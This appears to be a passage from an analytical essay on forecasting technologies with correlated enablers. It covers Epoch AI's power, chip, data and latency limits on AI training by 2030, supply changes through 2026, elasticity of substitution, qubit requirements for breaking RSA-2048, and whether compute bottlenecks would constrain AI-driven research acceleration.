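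An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is an even chance that such AI exists by 2040. With it, scanning and neuroscience each have a 90% chance of being ready by 2045, and without it each has a 30% chance. The chance that both are ready is then

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 45%

A forecaster who allows for AI in each separate forecast, but then assumes independence, gets 0.6², or 36%, while one who leaves AI out gets 0.3², or 9%. In this example, leaving the common driver out of the forecasts is a much larger error than ignoring the correlation it causes.

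Physical work would still take time after AI matches people at most mental work. From that point, the essay estimates 3 to 12 months for functionalization, 2 to 4 months for testing on mice, and another 2 to 4 for scanning a human brain. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature, regardless of how intelligent the experimenter is. The steps mostly have to follow one another, so together they would take 7 to 20 months if nothing went badly wrong. That seems optimistic, since nobody has yet completed the process even for a worm.

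Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. He is most doubtful about AI that mainly speeds up software, because the slow laboratory steps would then become the bottleneck. He is less doubtful about AI that can also run thousands of robots and microscopes in parallel, but someone would have to build those machines first.

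Brain emulation also depends on demand. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought AI could speed up brain emulation, but that it would probably arrive in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all. By then its main commercial purpose may be gone. The 2026 essay estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and that purpose-built AI would do the same mental work far more cheaply. Like the chip makers who kept improving their old machines, investors who have another way to reach the goal may stop paying for the late enablers. AI could therefore make every enabler of brain emulation easier to develop and still delay its arrival.

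## Power, chips, data and latency: the limits on AI training by 2030

The enablers of AI training are easier to measure than those of brain emulation, because large industries already sell most of them. In 2024, Epoch AI used those industries' figures and plans to estimate the largest training run a developer could carry out by 2030. A training run is the months of computation that produce one model.

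The computation in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would bring it to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took, and GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 had four years earlier. To find out whether such growth was physically possible, Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four inputs would allow. A run needs all four, so the lowest ceiling sets the limit:

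largest run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips. Epoch AI gave each of these ranges an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

| Ceiling | Largest run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 50 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | about 3,000 |
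| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | about 30 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit on larger runs, followed by chips.

### Power: 6 gigawatts for one run

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, and developers to double that by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. It also expected runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

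27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

Lengthening a run from Llama's 72 days to about seven months spreads the same energy over more time, which reduces the power required. A 72-day run would need about 17 gigawatts.

American data centres had a power capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 by 2030. Epoch AI expected uses other than AI to take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the trend required. Allowing for uncertainty in each step gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

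A single site would probably supply no more than 5 gigawatts, so the largest runs would have to use data centres in several regions. Epoch AI judged that fibre-optic links could carry the traffic between them. Its later article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out how 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre network could share a 10-gigawatt run, and concludes that this is technically feasible.

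The supply estimate was deliberately cautious, because it included only the growth that power companies and analysts already forecast. Developers could afford much more power, since it would cost only about 40% as much as the chips that used it. The obstacles were mostly delays, such as the ten years or so that a new transmission line typically takes.

### Chips, data and latency

To do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months, a developer would need about 16 million H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a finished chip. After allowing for better chips and for competition between companies, it gave a median estimate of 100 million H100 equivalents for a single run. That would allow 9 × 10²⁹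 FLOP, more than four times the trend.

The data ceiling depends on how much data a model of a given size needs. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each token (a short piece of text). Epoch AI used a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the model therefore has D/20 parameters, and

training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

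The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Continuing the trend would take about 820 trillion tokens, more than the web could supply if each token were used only once. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion, but nobody knows how many text tokens an image should count as, and Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290. It estimated that all usable data came to between about 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion tokens. The compute a run can use grows with the square of the amount of data, so this 50-fold uncertainty about data becomes a more than 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute.

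Latency limits training because some steps must happen in sequence. Developers feed data to the model in batches, and each batch changes the model before the next one starts. Within a batch, signals have to pass through every layer of the model and back, which takes at least about 120 microseconds per layer. With 60 million tokens in a batch, the largest run that fits into nine months is about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Such a run would process about ten batches a second, and adding chips would not make it faster. Larger batches would raise this limit up to a point, but the longer delays between distant chips would lower it. Even the low end of the final range of estimates is 15 times the trend.

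### How Epoch AI linked the inputs

Epoch AI drew thousands of random values for the inputs and linked them with the Gaussian copula described earlier. It chose the rank correlations by judgment. These measure whether high values of one input go with high values of another, whatever the units.

| Inputs | Rank correlation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in data-centre power and in chip production | 0.5 | Large investments in chips would bring investment in power |
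| Growth in data-centre power and size of the largest site | 0.5 | Larger sites suggest faster growth overall |
| Growth in data-centre power and bandwidth between sites | 0.3 | Companies that expand one would probably expand the other |
| Run length and growth in data-centre power | 0.5 | Developers would train for longer if power were scarce |
| Run length and growth in chip production | 0.5 | Developers would train for longer if chips were scarce |
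| Run length and growth in chip efficiency | −0.7 | Developers could train for longer if chips improved slowly |
| Stocks of text, images and video (each pair) | 0.7 | Plenty of one kind suggests plenty of the others |

If chips improve quickly, a rival who starts later on better chips can overtake a developer who is still partway through a long training run.

Two of the correlations in the table have signs that don't fit the reasons given for them. If developers train for longer when power is scarce, the length of training runs should correlate negatively with growth in power, but the table has +0.5. The correlation between run length and chip production has the same problem. With negative signs, longer runs would partly make up for a shortage, so extremely low and extremely high ceilings would both be rarer.

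Besides the copula, shared inputs link the ceilings. Run length affects the power, chip and latency ceilings, and the share of resources one company can put into one run affects the power and chip ceilings. The true correlation between the power and chip ceilings may therefore differ from 0.5.

Epoch AI treated data as uncorrelated with power and chips. This is reasonable for existing web pages, whose number doesn't depend on AI spending, but less so for data that developers buy or generate, because the investors who pay for power and chips also pay for that data. The 2024 ranges excluded generated data.

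The largest omission is willingness to invest. The chips and buildings for a run of this size would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI gave investment as the reason for linking chips to power, but didn't include it as a ceiling. Its estimate is therefore the largest run that would be possible if somebody chose to pay for it. Adding investment as a fifth ceiling could lower the estimate but not raise it.

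### What the correlation changes

A simplified version with only power and chips shows how much the dependence matters. It assumes the logarithm of each ceiling follows a bell curve with the 80% range given above. The lower of the two ceilings is then as follows.

| Correlation between the ceilings | Median (FLOP) | Average (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ to 8 × 10²⁹ |
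| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 5.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ to 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 10 × 10²⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |

A correlation of 0.5 raises the average by more than 60% and extends the high end of the range, because a very large run needs plentiful power and chips at the same time. The low end hardly changes, because a severe shortage of either is enough to prevent a large run.

These differences are small when converted into time. At fourfold growth a year, the rise in the median from 1.4 to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP equals about seven weeks of growth, and even perfect correlation would make a difference of only about three months. Whether runs become three times as long makes a larger difference, of more than nine months.

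The share of the world's chips that goes into one run matters even more. Epoch AI assumed that a single run could use about 26% of them. In its 2025 follow-up, it reported that the largest runs were using about 2.5%. This tenfold difference equals about 20 months of growth. The ceiling can still hold, because a company could choose to concentrate its chips in one run, but a forecaster who expects the largest run to reach the ceiling is assuming that a company will do so.

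### Revised estimates in 2025

Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest training run by 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure. It projected a higher power demand, about 10 gigawatts, because Epoch AI had come to expect developers to add chips instead of making runs much longer. Without longer runs, the 2024 calculation gives about 9 gigawatts for 10²⁹ FLOP, so the two estimates agree fairly well for runs of the same length.

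The follow-up argues that data as a whole won't run out by 2030, though public text written by people might. Developers increasingly generate training data with their own models, then keep the answers that pass a check by software or another model. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human data, from which it generated trillions more.

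Generating training data turns part of the data problem into a demand for chips. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating the data for a run might take about as much computation as the run itself. If so, a developer who ran out of human data would need twice the computation, which would mean a delay of about six months if computation grows fourfold a year. That is much less serious than a fixed limit on data, provided that generated data works well outside subjects such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Because data now depends partly on chips, treating the two as independent is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

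The follow-up described investment as a key uncertainty that interacts with every other bottleneck. It forecast that spending would continue on trend until at least 2028, because companies had already planned the next generation of data centres.

### Each tenfold increase takes longer to build

To work out when it has to start building, a company needs to know the lead time as well as the ceiling for 2030. In a separate analysis based on mid-2025 figures, Epoch AI estimated this lead time, from planning a project to using the resulting model, for different levels of investment.

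| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

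On these figures, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. If they pay for one stage and wait for the results before deciding on the next, the delays accumulate. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to reach $1 trillion around 2035.

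This five-year delay is far larger than any effect of correlation in the four-ceiling analysis, but less certain. Epoch AI gives the added lead time as about a year in one place and eight months in another, and considers four months plausible. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, or invest before they see results. The forecast covers a company's total computing, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

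So far, the leading companies have sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year by November 2026, and OpenAI's threefold. But a company can grow faster than the industry by taking over existing capacity. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which required no new construction.

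World chip supply is a better test of the lead-time argument. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

AI labs can grow faster than the world's total computing by renting chips from others, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips and power.

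### Supply has outgrown the 2024 estimates

Power and chips have both become available faster than Epoch AI projected in its central estimates in 2024. It projected that the capacity of North American AI data centres would grow 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 8 by mid-2026. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. The difference between North American and worldwide figures is probably not enough to explain the gap. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later.

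By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If new sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 400 million around the start of 2029. The 2024 median estimate of 100 million for a single training run implies roughly the same world total.

The largest single sites are also on course. Epoch AI reports that the most computing power at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in mid-2026 had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. At that pace, one site would have the 16 million needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, if it could get enough electricity.

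### Memory and processors now limit growth more than power

Shortages have continued despite faster growth in supply, because demand has grown even faster. The bottleneck in chip production has shifted as companies fixed each problem, much as it did with lithography machines. Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates Epoch AI uses. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would still leave supply about 10% short.

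Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. All three major makers of high-bandwidth memory have sold almost everything they can produce. Expanding production is hard partly because this memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines, just as chip makers once paid to speed up the development of EUV.

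The sold-out factories and the offers to pay for new ones are better evidence of a shortage of memory and packaging than the commonly cited share that AI companies use. The four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Almost nobody else needs that memory or packaging, so AI companies would take most of it even if there were plenty.

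Processor wafers are likely to be the next limit. In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI chips to take about 20% of the most advanced wafers by 2030. The Decoder reports a forecast that they will take about 86% of TSMC's capacity for N3, an advanced process, by 2027. Until now, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. Once AI companies use nearly all the wafers, further growth will require new factories, which take four to five years to build. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, argued that the supply of ASML's lithography machines would be the main limit on AI computing by 2030, and that US electricity supply would not be a problem.

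Stratechery reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a similar account in early 2026. Companies that run large data centres told him they had started arranging power five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. These customers want TSMC to build more factories, so they have a reason to stress the shortage of chips.

Others still regard power as the main problem. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* attributes the delay to the wait to connect to the electricity grid, which for a typical American power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, agree that the grid can't expand fast enough, but they expect more than half of the data-centre capacity added each year to have its own power supply by 2028. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros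 (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report that suppliers of on-site power equipment had firm orders for 75 gigawatts by September 2026. These orders are not yet working power plants, but they total more than twice the power that Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 showed as available for all American AI by 2030.

The two views are compatible, because a shortage of grid connections can delay a particular site while a shortage of chips limits the whole industry. Companies can get around the grid by buying gas turbines or fuel cells, but they have no comparable substitute for advanced memory and processors. So in late 2026, chips are the tightest of the four limits, with memory the scarcest component, and power is second. Epoch AI expected the reverse order, although it noted in 2024 that power would be easier to expand than chip production. Its forecast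 was for 2030, and power could become the tighter limit again if memory makers catch up. Data and latency still don't appear to limit the largest training runs.

Investors may stop funding larger training runs before power, chips, data or latency limits them, a possibility that Epoch AI set aside. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing or outside investors. Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

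## When more of one input makes up for less of another

Epoch AI set the limit on AI training at the lowest of four ceilings, as if no input could replace another. But its power estimate allowed a longer training run to make up for scarce power. Paul Christiano similarly argued that a surplus in one step of the ten-step AI forecast could cover a shortfall in another. Whether a technology needs all of its inputs is often a matter of degree, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

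### Measuring how well inputs replace each other

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), describes how much buyers change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. Suppose wages double relative to the price of machines. If firms then use four times as many machines per worker, σ is 2, because 4 is 2². If they keep the same mix, σ is 0.

The *constant-elasticity production function* assumes that σ is the same whatever the amounts:

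Y = [a × X₁^r + (1 − a) × X₂^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two inputs, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that says how much the first input counts. The function has three simple cases:

- **Strict bottleneck (σ approaches 0).** Y is the smaller of X₁ and X₂.
- **Product (σ = 1).** Y is X₁^a × X₂^(1 − a), so a given percentage increase in one input always raises output by the same percentage.
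- **Near-perfect substitutes (σ very large).** Y is the weighted sum a × X₁ + (1 − a) × X₂.

In the table, both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. The middle column gives the output after one input grows 100-fold while the other stays fixed. For the last column, one input doubles every year and the other every four years, and the technology arrives when output reaches 16.

| Elasticity | Output after one input grows 100-fold | Years until output reaches 16 |
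|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Very large | 50.5 | 4.9 |

The date depends heavily on σ when σ is below 1, but only slightly when it is above 1. A forecaster who is sure that σ is at least 1 doesn't need a precise value to predict the date to within two years.

When σ is below 1, the fixed input limits output, however much the other grows. With σ at 0.5, output can at most double. With σ at 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting output, and a 100-fold increase in one input raises output 7.5-fold, not much less than the 10-fold increase for a product. Economists call all inputs with σ below 1 *complements*, so knowing that inputs are complements isn't enough to predict how soon a bottleneck will matter.

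### Breaking RSA with a smaller quantum computer

Quantum code-breaking is an example of the product case. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, relies on a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two secret primes. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could.

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which make frequent errors. In the usual designs, engineers would combine hundreds of physical qubits, or more than a thousand, into one reliable "logical" qubit. A quantum attack on a cryptocurrency becomes possible when a machine has as many physical qubits as the attack needs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware advancing towards that number while better algorithms and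 error correction reduce it. Cutting the number tenfold brings an attack as much closer as making the machine ten times larger.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would require 20 million qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) cut that estimate about 20-fold without assuming better hardware. Part of the reduction comes from replacing a huge number with its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, 99 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other whole number below 221 leaves both remainders. The computer can work with one small remainder at a time, so it never has to hold the huge number in full.

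Researchers published several more estimates in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues) uses error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block but require links between qubits that aren't neighbours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues) assumes a kind of qubit that strongly suppresses one of the two main types of error, so mostly the other needs correcting. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau) keeps Gidney's hardware assumptions and saves time by looking up values for several primes at once.

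| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid, links between neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer links |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same as 2019 |

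Much of the improvement between 2019 and 2025 came from using fewer qubits for longer. Gidney's detailed figures are about 900,000 qubits for five days, or 107 million qubit-hours, which is only a third less than the 160 million in 2019. The change still brings the first attack closer, because a smaller machine can be built sooner and an attacker can usually wait a week.

Extra running time makes up for fewer qubits well in some ranges and badly in others, so a constant elasticity can't describe the tradeoff. A machine with 22,593 cat qubits would finish in three days. One with 27 times as many would finish 60 times as fast, in 1.25 hours, but one with 6% fewer would take eight days.

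The lowest figures also depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. The cat-qubit estimate needs qubits that go about 100 years without the type of error they suppress, far longer than anyone has measured. If they go only about an hour without one, the requirement doubles to about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues point out that Webster and colleagues' design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and its codes still lack efficient decoders (the programs that work out which errors have occurred). They suspect such a machine could be harder to build than a larger one with simple connections. A forecaster who compares the lowest requirement with the largest existing machine of a different kind will therefore expect an attack too soon.

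### When the machine grows and the requirement shrinks

Suppose the largest suitable machine has 1,000 qubits and the attack needs a million. The gap is 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The time to close it is

years = log₂(gap) / (doublings of the machine per year + halvings of the requirement per year)

If the requirement is ten doublings beyond current machines and stays fixed, machines that double every year will meet it in about ten years. If the requirement also halves every year, they will meet it in about five. A forecaster who extrapolates only the hardware would predict a date five years too late.

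The requirement has fallen more slowly than that. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), a paper on machines built from neutral atoms, reports a fall from about a billion qubits in 2010 to about a million in 2025. This implies a halving every 18 months, which would close the gap in six years.

The requirement may also stop falling. Gidney saw no way to cut it by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. If it halves every year but can fall only tenfold in total, machines must improve by the remaining factor of 100, and closing the gap takes 6.6 years.

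Pappalardo and colleagues call algorithms, hardware and error correction "rather independent" sources of progress. Their design casts some doubt on that, because its low-overhead error correction depends on an unusual kind of qubit. Codes that need fewer qubits but more connections could also slow the growth of machines. Funding, however, can make hardware and codes improve together, since an investor who pays for larger machines may also pay for better codes.

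In the product case, this dependence affects the spread of dates more than the median. Suppose the two rates each average one per year, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The median is five years whatever the correlation. If the rates are independent, the 80% range runs from 3.7 to 7.8 years. A correlation of 0.5 widens it to 3.5–9.0 years, and a correlation of −0.5 narrows it to 4.0–6.7 years.

Smooth doubling is a simplification. Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing advances in jumps, as engineers overcome successive obstacles to building larger machines, and that qubit counts are a poor measure of this progress. The published requirement can also lag behind the true one. Babbush and colleagues withheld their own circuits for attacking Bitcoin's encryption and released only a cryptographic proof of the circuits' existence and size.

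### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

AI companies need both researchers and computing power to improve their algorithms. If AI systems take over the researchers' work, the supply of labour could grow enormously while the number of chips hardly changes. How much faster research would go depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

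Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the years ran from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants, which gives

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

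They could then estimate σ from how strongly the mix of inputs changed with relative prices. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ using the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the leading models, instead of its raw compute. Researchers need some experiments at that size because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and these experiments take more compute as the leading models grow. The number a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,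 which would mean a strict bottleneck.

An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest models need 100 times as much of it, and wages don't change. A company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. If we measure the input as compute, its price fell tenfold and its use per employee rose 100-fold, so σ is 2. If we measure it as experiments, each one costs ten times as much, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0.

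With equal weights on research labour and compute, increasing labour 100-fold without adding compute would raise research output about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58, and not at all if σ is 0.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to use total headcount, which includes sales and office staff, and estimate many wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

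They checked the results in several ways and judged them similar each time. The second estimate stayed near or below zero, but the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That is within sampling error of 1, so it is no longer evidence that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

One argument for the second version is that adding training compute to the equation changed σ greatly, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. But Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute, which weakens this test. An argument against the second version is that better researchers could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If AI researchers became much better at predicting a large model's behaviour from a tiny one, they could run many more useful experiments on the same chips. The second version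 holds that skill fixed, so its estimate of σ doesn't rule this out.

### The scarcest task sets the pace

Economists have a similar debate about the whole economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term *weak links* for essential parts whose failure the other parts can't make up for. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, despite the quality of its other parts. In the production function, weak links are tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

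Jones's main evidence is the history of computing. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. In the abstract of his working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

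Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their figures include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by then, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones considers.

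That disagreement is largely about dates, and both sides could accept the same elasticity. Past computers did a limited set of tasks extremely fast, so their history is good evidence that doing some tasks faster can't replace doing the others. It is much weaker evidence about how long machines will be unable to do those other tasks.

### Weak links inside AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the weak-link idea to AI research. In this model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. People do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli sets σ between tasks at 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

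Even with unlimited compute, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − capability)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do half of the tasks, research can go at most about six times as fast as with people alone, because the people can all move to the other half. If AI can do 90%, the ceiling rises to about 370 times, so the last few tasks have a disproportionately large effect on the ceiling. If σ were 0, the ceilings would be only 2 and 10 times.

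Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli finds that research can keep accelerating with no extra chips or people only if both kinds of progress produce more than one doubling each time total past research doubles. For capability, the quantity that must double is the ceiling above. The slower of the two sets the long-run pace.

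The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Capability passed the test in 85% of draws, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Multiplying 85% by 56% gives 48%, close to the 49% observed, even though both tests use the same estimate of how fast research staff has grown.

Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. The inputs can still be related, since a good period for AI software would probably speed up both kinds of progress. However they are related, the limits on joint probabilities keep the answer between 41% and 56%, provided the separate figures are right. The rate of efficiency progress is a larger source of doubt, and learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2%, because the model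 already assumes that σ is below 1 and the efficiency test doesn't use it.

The model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, which may be a strict bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Including it as another complement would lower the 49%. Tadepalli also leaves out AI that is better than any human researcher at choosing which experiments to run, and including that might raise the figure.

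### Which rule should a forecaster use?

The elasticity determines how to combine separate forecasts, and also which way correlation moves the result.

| Elasticity | How to combine the inputs | Effect of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Take the latest arrival | Earlier date |
| Near 1 | Multiply the inputs, which means adding their growth rates, with weights | Similar median, wider range |
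| Very large | Add the inputs, so the fastest-growing one soon dominates | Usually a later date |

Using the wrong rule can shift the forecast date more than ignoring correlation does. In the first example, where one input doubled every year and the other every four years, the date was 16 years away with a strict bottleneck and about five years away with near-perfect substitutes. In the earlier example of three enablers due in 2035, a correlation of 0.5 moved the average date by 1.2 years.

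When the evidence supports two very different elasticities, it is better to calculate a date from each than to average the elasticities. Suppose a forecaster thinks Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are equally likely and treats the negative one as 0. In the first example, the two estimates give 5.2 and 16 years, and each gets half the probability. The average elasticity, 1.29, gives 5.8 years, which leaves out the even chance of a delay more than ten years longer.

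## AI timelines when algorithms depend on compute

Most AI timeline models predict that advanced AI will arrive in the year when effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, passes some threshold. But multiplying the two doesn't explain why algorithms improve. If researchers would have found better methods just as fast with far less computing power, a forecaster can extrapolate the two trends separately. If they needed the computing power to find those methods, or to benefit from them, a chip shortage would slow both trends.

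### How timeline models join the two

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement and how fast affordable compute would grow. She projected the two trends separately, so a slump in chip supply would not have changed her forecast for algorithms.

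Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE kept the comparison with the brain but linked the trends in compute and algorithms. They divide AI research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over. Software progress depends on labour and on the compute available for experiments, so a shortage of compute also slows progress in algorithms.

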